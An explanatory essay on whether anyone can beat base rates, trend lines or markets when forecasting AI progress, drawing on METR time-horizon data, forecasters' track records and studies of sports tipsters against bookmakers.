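# Should anyone be expected to beat base rates when forecasting AI progress?

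## What it means to beat a base rate

AI forecasting is the practice of making dated, numerical predictions about what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, how much people will pay for it, and when it will match human ability. Academics, staff at AI companies, independent research groups and people who compete in forecasting tournaments all take part. Their predictions rest partly on judgement, but a simple alternative is to forecast with a rule that anyone can apply. One such rule is to use the base rate, which is how often something of a given kind has happened before, as the forecast without further judgement. Another is to assume that the recent trend will continue.

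In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has been forecasting AI since the early 2020s, predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence the longest time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would report by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 50%. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, so a forecast of no change would have been about five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and another year at that pace would bring the record to somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of roughly 40.

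Most of that forecast came from the trend, which gave just under 20 hours. Cotra raised it to 24 because recent doublings might have been faster than the long-run ones. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They used new and harder tasks, so the figure isn't an exact test of Cotra's forecast, and the year still has a few weeks to run. So far, though, the January forecast looks good, the trend looks slightly worse, "nothing changes" looks far worse, and the revised guess looks too high by a factor of nearly four.

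One forecast isn't enough to tell whether a reader in January should have trusted Cotra over the trend line. The same doubt applies to everyone who publishes predictions about AI. The general question is whether anyone has shown enough skill at forecasting AI progress that others should expect them to beat a simple rule, and if so, on which questions and by how much.

### Simple rules and market prices

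Forecasters calculate a base rate from a set of past cases called the reference class. Suppose someone wants the chance that machines will take over a given occupation within ten years. The reference class might be all occupations in all past decades, or only those that faced a machine able to do most of the work. The first class gives a tiny probability and the second a much larger one. Although a base rate involves no judgement about the case at hand, the forecaster still has to decide which past cases to count.

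Many questions about AI concern a number that changes over time, and there are two other simple rules for forecasting these. The no-change forecast is that the number will stay at its latest value. Trend extrapolation predicts that it will keep changing at its recent rate. A naive baseline is any forecast made by a simple fixed rule like these and used as a comparison for a forecaster. Comparing forecasters with such baselines is a practice that comes from meteorology. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally random chance, persistence (no change) or climatology (the base rate of the local weather).

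A trend extrapolation depends on how far back the forecaster looks. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. A time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would grow to about 16 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, or about 39 hours if it doubled every four. Both are trend extrapolations, and which of them a forecast of 24 hours beats depends on the outcome.

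A market price is harder to beat than any of these. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Traders know the base rate, so if the price falls well below it for no good reason, somebody buys until the gap closes. The price comes to reflect the trend, recent news and published expert forecasts in the same way. To beat it, a forecaster must know something that people with money at stake have missed, or weigh the same facts better than they do.

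The Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets on sports and film takings had errors only 3 to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. Those models were already better than a base rate. The sports model, for example, used home advantage and each team's record of wins and losses. A forecaster can therefore beat the base rate comfortably and still lose to the market, so beating the base rate doesn't show that a forecast is worth betting on.

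### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts of yes/no events usually come as probabilities, and the standard way to grade them is the Brier score. For each question, take the gap between the probability given and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), square it, and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. The number means little by itself, because some sets of questions are easier than others. The skill score corrects for this by giving the share of a baseline's error that the forecaster removes:

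Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Zero means no better than the baseline, 1 means perfection, and a negative value means that the rule would have done better alone.

If 20 of 100 yes/no questions resolve yes, a forecaster who knows only the base rate says 20% every time. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.8² = 0.64 on each of the 20 events that happen and 0.2² = 0.04 on each of the 80 that don't. The total is 12.8 + 3.2 = 16, so the Brier score, which is the average squared gap, is 0.16. A second forecaster sorts the questions into two piles. She says 40% on 40 questions, of which 16 resolve yes, and 6.7% on the other 60, of which 4 do. Her squared gaps add up to 9.6 on the first pile and about 3.7 on the second, for a Brier score of about 0.133.

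| Forecast | Brier score | Skill score against "always 20%" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on all 100 questions | 0.25 | −0.56 |
| 20% on all 100 questions | 0.16 | 0 |
| 40% on 40 questions, 6.7% on 60 | 0.133 | 0.17 |
| 80% on 40 questions, 6.7% on 60 | 0.197 | −0.23 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The person who always says 20% has perfect calibration, since exactly 20% of the events happen. So does the forecaster with two piles: 16 out of 40 is 40%, and 4 out of 60 is 6.7%. What separates them is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Only the second forecaster has any. Her skill score of 0.17 comes entirely from knowing which questions belong in which pile, and a forecaster who boasts of good calibration alone has claimed nothing that the base rate can't match. (Whether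 100 questions are enough to rule out luck is another matter.)

The forecaster in the last row of the table has the same knowledge but too much confidence. He sorts the questions into the same two piles but says 80% where 40% would be right, and he scores worse than someone who knows nothing about any individual question. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows how to separate the two effects. Replacing each stated probability with the frequency at which events given that probability occurred produces a recalibrated score. The drop from the base rate's score to the recalibrated score measures discrimination, and the gap between the recalibrated score and the forecaster's real one measures bad calibration. Here discrimination lowers the score by 0.027 and overconfidence raises it by 0.064, so the forecaster's score is 0.16 − 0.027 + 0.064 = 0.197.

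*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how, in 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% of them correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes occurred on only 51 occasions. Finley could still tell when tornadoes were more likely. One came 28 of the 100 times he forecast it, and 23 of the 2,703 times he didn't, which is under 1%. He scored worse than Gilbert's constant forecast because he treated a 28% chance of a tornado as a yes.

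If Finley's yes counts as 100% and his no as 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, compared with 0.018 for the base rate, which gives a skill score of about −0.9. If yes counts as 28% and no as 0.85%, the skill score is 0.14. Finley scored 0.216 on a measure Gilbert proposed, which gives credit only for hits beyond what random guessing would produce. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false alarm rate from the hit rate and got 0.523. These scores all describe the same 2,803 forecasts, so a claim that someone beat the base rate needs to specify both the score and the baseline.

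For forecasts of a quantity, another measure of error replaces the Brier score, and the division works the same way. Suppose the final answer to Cotra's question turned out to be 27 hours. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so a logarithmic scale suits them. On that scale, the error of her 24-hour forecast would be about 93% smaller than that of the no-change forecast, but only about two-thirds smaller than that of a trend forecast of 19 hours. Even the second figure may overstate her advantage, because METR (2026) puts the historical error bars on its time horizons at a factor of about two in each direction. If the true value were 13.5 hours, the trend forecast would have been closer than Cotra's.

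### What AI forecasters forecast

Some of the people who forecast AI are domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject rather than their past forecasting accuracy. Others are superforecasters, who earned the title through high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world events such as elections and wars. Their skill on such questions looks substantial. Astral Codex Ten puts the professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, 0.13 Brier points ahead of guessing 50% on everything, compared with 0.04 for prediction markets on sports. But guessing 50% is an easy benchmark to beat. In the example above, always saying 20% beats it by 0.09 without distinguishing between questions, so some of the 0.13 may reflect only the knowledge that most dramatic events don't happen.

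Their questions about AI are mostly about benchmark scores, time horizons, company revenue and the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way to score them. Because improving models eventually approach the maximum score on a single benchmark, forecasters also use composites such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 37 benchmarks in January 2026. The top score then was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra forecast 169 for the end of 2026, within half a point of the trend. That may well be the sensible forecast, but it can't show much skill over trend extrapolation, whatever the outcome.

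Time horizons take more work to produce. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Time horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work alone. A 50% time horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on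 about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The measure becomes less reliable at long time horizons, where forecasters most want it. METR's older task set had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. It has also found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at and operating a computer screen. Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not be equal progress, though extending a straight line through doublings assumes they are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that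 take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

Revenue looks firmer, provided that the question specifies which revenue. Cotra forecast December revenue multiplied by twelve for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined. Her forecast was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. The choice of measure matters a great deal for companies growing this fast. In 2025, their combined December revenue multiplied by twelve was $30.5 billion, while their actual revenue for the year was close to $17 billion.

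Benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue are known within a year or two, and anyone can then compare the forecast with the rule, but the date of AGI takes longer to settle. A forecast of that date, usually a probability distribution over years, is called an AI timeline, and definitions of the target vary. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November 2026 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team without AI. Other people's dates are much later. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes current discussion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and reports that Cotra's well-known report from the early 2020s centred on the 2050s.

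Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 in time to decide whether to act on it. Even the 2027 forecast may be hard to score, since no company is likely to test the definition by firing its researchers. In practice, people use quantities they can check as evidence about when AGI will arrive. For example, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* begins its review of the year's evidence with AI revenue and METR's graph. That inference needs a separate defence, because a forecaster could be very good at predicting next year's revenue and have no idea when AGI will arrive.

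## Four answers to the question

People who write about AI forecasting disagree over whom, if anyone, to trust over a simple rule. Sceptics would trust only people who have shown skill on questions of the same kind. Others would trust people with a proven general record, especially superforecasters. Some prefer people who know AI, and some think AI progress is steady enough to forecast with a trend line. These answers overlap, and a few of the people below give more than one.

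### Nobody, until they prove it

Sceptics point out that many people who sell predictions about football, company profits, wars or elections do no better than a rule their customers could have applied for free. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began studying political forecasts in 1984, says in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that on some kinds of question experts struggle to beat "minimalist benchmarks", such as simple extrapolation or a chimpanzee throwing darts. On this view, anyone who claims to foresee AI progress carries the burden of proof, and credentials and a plausible story don't meet it, because forecasters in those other fields had them too.

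Futurism is probably the closest field to AI timelines. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the blogger Dan Luu reviewed the futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to judge, and found that all of them had poor records.

The post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* applies the same standard to AI timelines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had said that an opponent lacked a forecasting track record, and the post replies that Yudkowsky has no meaningful one either. It argues that readers have learned to recognize such boasts from financial pundits but have had less practice with AI. Ben Landau-Taylor of Bismarck Analysis, a research firm, makes a related complaint about averages of many people's forecasts. In a passage that *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*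 quotes, he cites Tetlock and other researchers and says that predictions of AGI are very far from meeting the known criteria for such averages to be useful.

The most detailed sceptical argument comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They discuss the chance that AI causes human extinction, but much of their reasoning also applies to forecasting the date of AGI. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a track record. No past cases resemble extinction by AI. Theory works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. The nearest equivalent for AGI is to assume that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much less reliable. That leaves personal judgement,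 which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

They argue that a track record can't settle which group to believe. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should treat that record as evidence for the landing. A habit of overestimating rare events also has little effect on a forecaster's score. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this habit adds only about 0.0000003 to her average Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. Underestimates can be penalized far more heavily.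 Under the logarithmic score, another common measure, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

The argument about rare events has much less force against AI timelines, where people disagree over 10% versus 50% and not over 1% versus one in a million. The one about aliens applies in full. Replying to them, Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defended putting probabilities on unique and distant events, for policy as well as in general. (Hickman worked at Metaculus, the forecasting website.)

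### People with a proven general record

Tetlock agrees with much of what sceptics say about experts, but he thinks some people can forecast. From 2011 his team competed in a tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, on questions about Syria's civil war, Greece's place in the euro and Spanish bond yields. He credits the team's success to choosing people who were good at abstract reasoning and treated their beliefs as hypotheses, training them in probability, putting them into teams, and combining their forecasts with extra weight on the most recent and the best.

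The team's last step was to move the averaged forecast further from 50%. Suppose five advisers each say 70%. If they all read the same report, the combined answer is 70%, but if each relied on different evidence, it should be higher. Tetlock's statisticians turned 70% into about 85%. Starting from even odds, that is roughly what two independent advisers would justify, so the statisticians in effect assumed that the forecasters shared much, but not all, of their information.

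The case for trusting superforecasters on AI rests on the source of their skill. Nobody is an expert on Syria, the euro and the South China Sea at once, so people who did well on all of them must have relied on something more general. Tetlock and Dan Gardner attribute their success to habits of thinking that "any intelligent, thoughtful, determined person" can learn, in a passage reproduced in Principus' *Superforecasting* (2022). If so, the habits should help with AI as well. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has kept testing its forecasters, and Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, found their errors 35.9% smaller than those of users of the company's public website on the same questions. That result compares them only with other people, so it doesn't give their margin over a naive baseline.

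Even if the skill is general, people who have it can disagree about AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a group of 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an outstanding record, gave about 28% by 2030, using the same definition. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's members had taken much more interest in AI than the superforecasters had. Either could explain some of the gap, but a reader who trusted proven forecasters would still have had to choose between dates 18 years apart.

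The best general forecasters may soon be machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extends a trend line to estimate when AI will catch up with the best people. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Tetlock said in June 2026 that AI may soon come very close to the best people or surpass them. Good Judgment's Warren Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newest models and the superforecasters have never answered the same questions. He names emerging technology as one of the messy subjects where nobody has compared the two directly.

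### People who know AI

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly, thinks superforecasters' opinions about AI should hardly change anyone's mind. He would defer to people who have a good record on the exact subject, or who belong to a profession that selects strongly for being right, such as mathematics, where others can check the proofs. He would also defer to people whose arguments keep turning out to be correct, or who are honest and much cleverer than he is. In his view, superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks, and those he has talked to seem reasonable but don't know much about the subject.

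Larsen accepts base rates but thinks most of the disagreement is over which one to use. Someone who classes AI as a new technology will notice that new technologies have never wiped out humanity. Larsen instead compares AI to the arrival of a new and smarter species. On his view, knowledge of AI matters because it helps a forecaster pick the reference class.

It also lets a forecaster model what drives progress. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects the automation of AI research to set off a surge in capabilities, a view that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also describes. On this view, AI systems that do more of the research will produce better systems sooner, and those will do still more of it. If that's right, a line fitted to past progress will eventually be too low, because people did nearly all the research for most of that period.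 If a bottleneck such as computing power holds the process back, the line may predict progress better than the model.

Luu's review offers some support for specialists. The relatively accurate predictors he found, including Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft, knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes. But Luu had to pick them from memory, choosing people he already believed had decent records. They are therefore better evidence about what good predictors have in common than about how well experts usually predict.

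Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting it. 80,000 Hours notes that a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish AI papers without any talent for judging trends across the field. In a survey of thousands of published researchers, the median date for AI to do every task better or more cheaply than people was 2047. The same researchers gave only a 20% chance that AI would be able to automate every occupation by 2079, which is hard to reconcile with their first answer because occupations consist of tasks. Leaders of AI companies know more than anyone else about the next generation of systems, but their optimism also helps them raise money.

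Another difficulty is that an outsider can easily check only one of Larsen's conditions, the track record. A reader must already know a good deal about AI to tell whether someone's arguments about it are correct, and a reader who knows that much has less need to defer to anybody. Larsen accepts that he is using his own views to dismiss the superforecasters' views.

### Nobody needs to, because the trend is enough

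A trend line avoids the problem of whom to trust, because anyone can draw and check one without relying on a forecaster who may have a company to promote. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, comes close to this position after reviewing his own forecasts. In March 2025 he listed what a continuation of the trend would mean for AI by the end of 2026, and about half of the items turned out too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that he had two trends to choose from. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new. The faster pace lasted, and by the end of 2025 he had switched to it. He reports that his forecasts became more accurate.

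His other mistake was not fully appreciating that on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who adds two points a year will expect 6% after one more year and 8% after two, while one who doubles the score each year will expect 8% and then 16%.

The choice of horizontal axis matters too. *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier post on long-range prediction, recommends looking at trends in many inputs to innovation, not only at the passage of years. If AI improves because companies use more computing power, a forecast tied to computing power will show slower progress when the companies stop building data centres, but one tied to the calendar won't.

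Ray Kurzweil is the best-known example of a forecaster who relied on exponential trends, and Luu rates his accuracy at 7%. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He said it was already rising by almost half a year per year, but Luu puts the American figure at 0.2 years, and at 0.1 for the longest-lived groups. A linear extrapolation of the data would have been much more accurate, so Kurzweil's failure is stronger evidence against assuming that everything accelerates than against extrapolation.

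Kurzweil's computing forecasts are a harder case for trend followers, because some knowledge of the field would have produced a better forecast than extending the curve. He expected growth in computer performance to accelerate, but chip engineers at the time knew that smaller transistors would soon stop delivering the speed gains they used to. Luu recalls that even undergraduate courses covered the problem.

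### Where the answers part

**Does forecasting skill exist where anyone can check it?** Tetlock says it does, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that measuring it has been invaluable in geopolitics. The sceptics still question how large it is. Astral Codex Ten suggests that its size depends on how much there is to know about the subject. Even the easiest sports question might be only 90% certain, because upsets happen, while an easy question about world events could be 99% certain. AI might leave even more room for skill, in which case the poor record of sports tipsters is weak evidence about AI forecasting.

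**Which baseline is fair?** Trend extrapolation is harder to beat on AI than "nothing changes", but picking the right one of the two trends in early 2025 already required judgement. So does deciding whether to compare AI to new species or to new technologies.

**What does the AI record show?** Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, found the two groups about equally accurate overall, though both underestimated AI progress. The findings are compatible because the tournament also covered subjects such as climate, nuclear war and pandemics.

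**Can anyone verify the skill?** An article that Luu cites put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%. Luu graded the same list of predictions that the article relied on and got 7%. Grades can differ this much when predictions are vague. Hatch proposes a contest in which everyone gets the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules, with enough questions for the results to be meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even this would show nothing about skill at forecasting events unlike those in the contest.

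**Does skill carry over to long ranges?** Most of Tetlock's IARPA questions looked no more than 12 months ahead, and 80,000 Hours warns that skill at those may not extend to radically new events decades away. Tetlock proposes linking short-range questions to long-range ones through early signs. In his example, an early sign of widespread robotic warfare by 2025 would be a walking robot completing an army navigation course without a tether by 2020. Experts judged this 2.5 times as likely if the world was heading for robotic warfare as if it wasn't. Someone who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 2.5 to 4, or about 38%, if the robot succeeded. Forecasters can be scored on the robot within a few years, but the 2.5 came from the experts' judgement, and Tetlock says the method depends on their being right.

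## Sports tipsters against bookmakers and simple rules

Sports tipsters predict thousands of events a year, and each has a clear result, so their records are among the easiest to check. A tipster can pass or fail three separate tests. The first is to pick more winners than a fixed rule, such as "the home side wins". The second is to give tips that, combined with the odds, forecast better than the odds alone. The third is to make a profit, which takes more than a slight edge because bookmakers pay out less than fair odds would. If a bookmaker returns £1.90 for each winning £1 bet on either side of an even contest, a bettor must win 52.6% of the time to break even.

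### Picking winners

*Predicting the outcomes of National Football League games* (Boulier and Stekler, 2003) checked the weekly picks of the *New York Times* sports editor in 1,212 games between 1994 and 2000. The editor picked the winner 59.7% of the time. Always picking the home team would have been right 61.1% of the time, and always picking the team placed higher in the newspaper's own statistical ranking would have been right 60.8% of the time. The editor could see that ranking and also knew about injuries and the weather.

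His shortfall against the home-team rule is small enough to be bad luck. If his true success rate had been 61.1%, he would have had a 17% chance of doing this badly. Better prediction was possible, because the betting market's favourite won 65.8% of the games. Local knowledge didn't help him. He picked the winner in 54.7% of games involving one of the two New York teams and in 60.5% of the rest.

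One editor is a small sample of experts, and Boulier and Stekler also give the records of four former players and coaches over the full seasons from 1996 to 1998. Cris Collinsworth was right 66 to 69% of the time each year, which is about as good as the betting market, while Jerry Glanville managed 57 to 61%. (The comparison is loose, since the market's figures leave out the first weeks of each season, and the best of four people will look good partly by luck.)

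Studies of other sports also give mixed results. *Forecasting sport* (Forrest and Simmons, 2000) found that three newspaper tipsters in English football did better than random picks but worse than always backing the home side. In *Modelling the Behaviour and Performance of Australian Football Tipsters* (Amor and Griffiths, 2003), most of the five Melbourne newspaper tipsters passed simple tests of this kind.

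Knowing a lot about a sport may raise a person's confidence more than their accuracy. Andersson, Ekman and Edman (2003), in *Forecasting the fast and frugal way*, asked about 250 people to predict the first round of the 2002 football World Cup. The sports journalists, coaches and keen fans among them were no more accurate than people who knew little about football, though they overestimated how well they had done. A rule that followed the world rankings beat most of the participants. Giving the less knowledgeable people extra information raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In a study described by the University of Reading, 150 people each forecast the scores of all 380 Premier League matches in 2017/18. When they revised a forecast, they usually made it worse, and they tended to change the number of goals by too much.

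### Adding information to the odds

A tipster who loses to a simple rule may still know something useful. To find out, researchers fit a statistical model that predicts results from public information, then add the tip and see whether the predictions improve. When Boulier and Stekler tested the *New York Times* editor this way, his picks added nothing they could detect beyond the ranking and home advantage. They also built a model of the editor that consistently gave the ranking and home advantage the weights he usually gave them. The model was wrong 38.8% of the time and the editor 40%. The difference is small, but it suggests that departing from his usual weights did not improve his picks.

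Some tipsters do better. One of the three in Forrest and Simmons had information that recent results didn't contain, as did two of the five in Amor and Griffiths. These tests compare tips with public statistics, though, and the odds are harder to beat because they already reflect most of what bettors know.

Spann and Skiera (2009), in *Sports forecasting*, compared tipsters with bookmakers' odds and a prediction market over three seasons of Germany's top football league, using between 678 and 837 games depending on the comparison. The odds and the prediction market were equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the tipsters. The tips still had some value. According to Brown and Reade (2018), in *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds*, the betting market in the German study picked the winner 53.7% of the time alone and 56.5% of the time when combined with the tipsters' pooled picks.

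For their own, much larger study, Brown and Reade collected 1.79 million tips that 4,995 randomly chosen members of Oddsportal, an odds-comparison website, had posted between 2012 and early 2017. The site ranks its members by the return a bettor would have made from their tips, but awards no prizes. At the same odds, an outcome was 1.6 percentage points more likely to happen if more than half of the tipsters on that bet backed it.

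They suggest that the ranking may explain why amateurs could improve on prices set by people with money at stake. To climb a league table, a tipster has to differ from everyone else, which encourages members to rely on what they know privately and ignore what is public. This makes individual tips unreliable, but averaging many of them partly cancels the errors and keeps the private information.

Brown and Reade repeated the analysis with only the tipsters whose past return was better than that of the median tipster on the same event, and then with only the more experienced tipsters. Neither group did better than the whole crowd. A good record on this site was therefore little help in deciding whom to follow, although the test was crude because it kept about half of the tipsters rather than only the top few.

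### Making a profit

In the German study, bets based on the combined forecasts of the market and the tipsters won more often but still lost 9.1% of the money staked, because the state-owned bookmaker took a 25% fee. Spann and Skiera calculate that bettors could have made a profit with a fee of about 12% if they had used the prediction market's forecasts and bet only on selected games.

Oddsportal's average odds were much more generous. Betting on everything would have lost 2.3%. Following the majority whenever at least two tipsters had posted a tip would have made a profit of 1.3% over 68,339 bets. Returns on single bets vary widely, but with that many independent bets, luck would produce a profit this large less than one time in a thousand. The profit disappears if the rule includes bets with only one tip, which roughly break even. Brown and Reade think a careful bettor could have done somewhat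 better by taking the best odds on offer instead of the average.

*Expert performance and crowd wisdom* (Butler, Butler and Eakins, 2020) reports the best result for individual experts. Over three Premier League seasons, former professional footballers who worked as pundits forecast scores better than laypeople did, and betting on their forecasts would have made a profit. Betting on the forecasts of either the laypeople or the crowd would have lost money.

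Racing tipsters have done worse in 2026. The Racing Post, a British horse racing newspaper, keeps a running table of the returns from betting £1 on each newspaper tipster's pick in every race. Backing the favourite in all 9,189 races counted so far this year would have returned 88.8% of the money staked. All nine newspaper tipsters did worse, from 88.2% for *The Times* down to 80.9% for the *Daily Mirror*. The gap between the favourite and *The Times* is too small to mean much, but none of the nine came close to a profit. Backing the favourite is a less naive rule than backing the home side, because the odds reflect the knowledge of everyone who has placed a bet.

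Some people are skilled at forecasting sport, and much of that skill ends up in the odds. Levitt (2002) studied prices and bets from a season of American football and found that bookmakers predicted games better than their customers did and set prices that exploited customers' biases. *Odd-setters as forecasters* (Forrest, Goddard and Simmons, 2005) found that odds-setters in English football improved over five years in which competition probably made errors more expensive. They did at least as well as a statistical model built to compete with them. These experts lose money when they're wrong, whereas newspaper tipsters usually don't.

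### How much there is to know

If even good forecasters gain little over a simple rule, the subject itself may be hard to forecast. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared markets with two kinds of simple forecast. For American football, the cruder forecast gave the home team a 58% chance of winning each game, the historical base rate. The better model added to that 58% half the difference between the two teams' winning percentages over their last 16 games. If the home team had won 75% of its games and the visitors 25%, for example, the model gave the home team 58 + 25 = 83%. For films, the cruder forecast was that every film would take $8.1 million in its opening weekend, and the better model used the numbers of screens and web searches.

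| What they forecast | Crude forecast's error | Simple model's error | Market's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| American football: home team's chance of winning | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| American football: final margin, in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball: home team's chance of winning | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Film takings (natural logarithm) | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Measured by root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome), the market was 3% better than the simple model at forecasting football margins and 6% better at forecasting film takings. Even an online poll that paid people three cents per prediction, right or wrong, matched the simple model at forecasting football winners. Goel and colleagues concluded that two or three facts provided nearly all the predictive power, and that further information brought sharply diminishing returns.

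Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2026 that these results make forecasting skill look smaller than it is. Knowing the two teams' records cuts the error in predicting the football margin by 0.8 points, and using the market cuts it by another 0.4, so the market adds half as much as knowing how good the teams are. He also thinks sport is a bad guide to other subjects because it is "optimized against prediction". Leagues cap wages and give weak teams the first choice of new players, since few people would watch if the result were obvious.

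Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record (37% of the total). The crude forecast got worse, as expected, with an error of 15.1 points, but the simple model (13.5) stayed close to the two markets (13.0 and 13.2). Their film results are a stronger answer. Nobody designs film releases to be unpredictable, and the crude forecast was typically off by a factor of nearly seven. The simple model cut that to a factor of 2.0 and the market to 1.9. Experts can have little to add even in a highly predictable subject if one or two public facts account for most of what anyone can predict.

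Alexander's main evidence that skilled forecasters gain more outside sport is that Metaculus professionals beat a 50% guess by 0.13 Brier points, while sports markets beat it by only 0.04. How much of each gain is skill depends on the base rate. In American football the base rate is 58%, so always forecasting 58% gains less than 0.01 over a 50% guess, which leaves about 0.03 of the market's 0.04 as skill. If only 20% of the Metaculus questions resolved yes, the professionals' advantage over the base rate would be 0.04, hardly more than in sport. If 35% did, it would be about 0.11. Alexander's comparison is convincing only if the share was closer to 35%.

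Alexander has also estimated how much better forecasts could get. Suppose a prediction market gives a 50% chance to something that will happen. If the best possible AI improved on top human forecasters by as much as prediction markets improved on Goel's simple models, its forecast would average 54%. A more optimistic comparison, based on chess programs' lead over grandmasters, gives 62%. The conversions behind these numbers are rough, and Alexander admits to guessing some of them.

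### Whether AI progress resembles sport

Alexander's explanation for why sport is unpredictable mostly doesn't apply to AI, because AI has no league that holds back the strongest company to keep the race exciting. But predicting which of several well-matched companies will have the top-scoring model next month is a bit like predicting who will win a football match, and even an excellent forecaster might not do much better than the odds.

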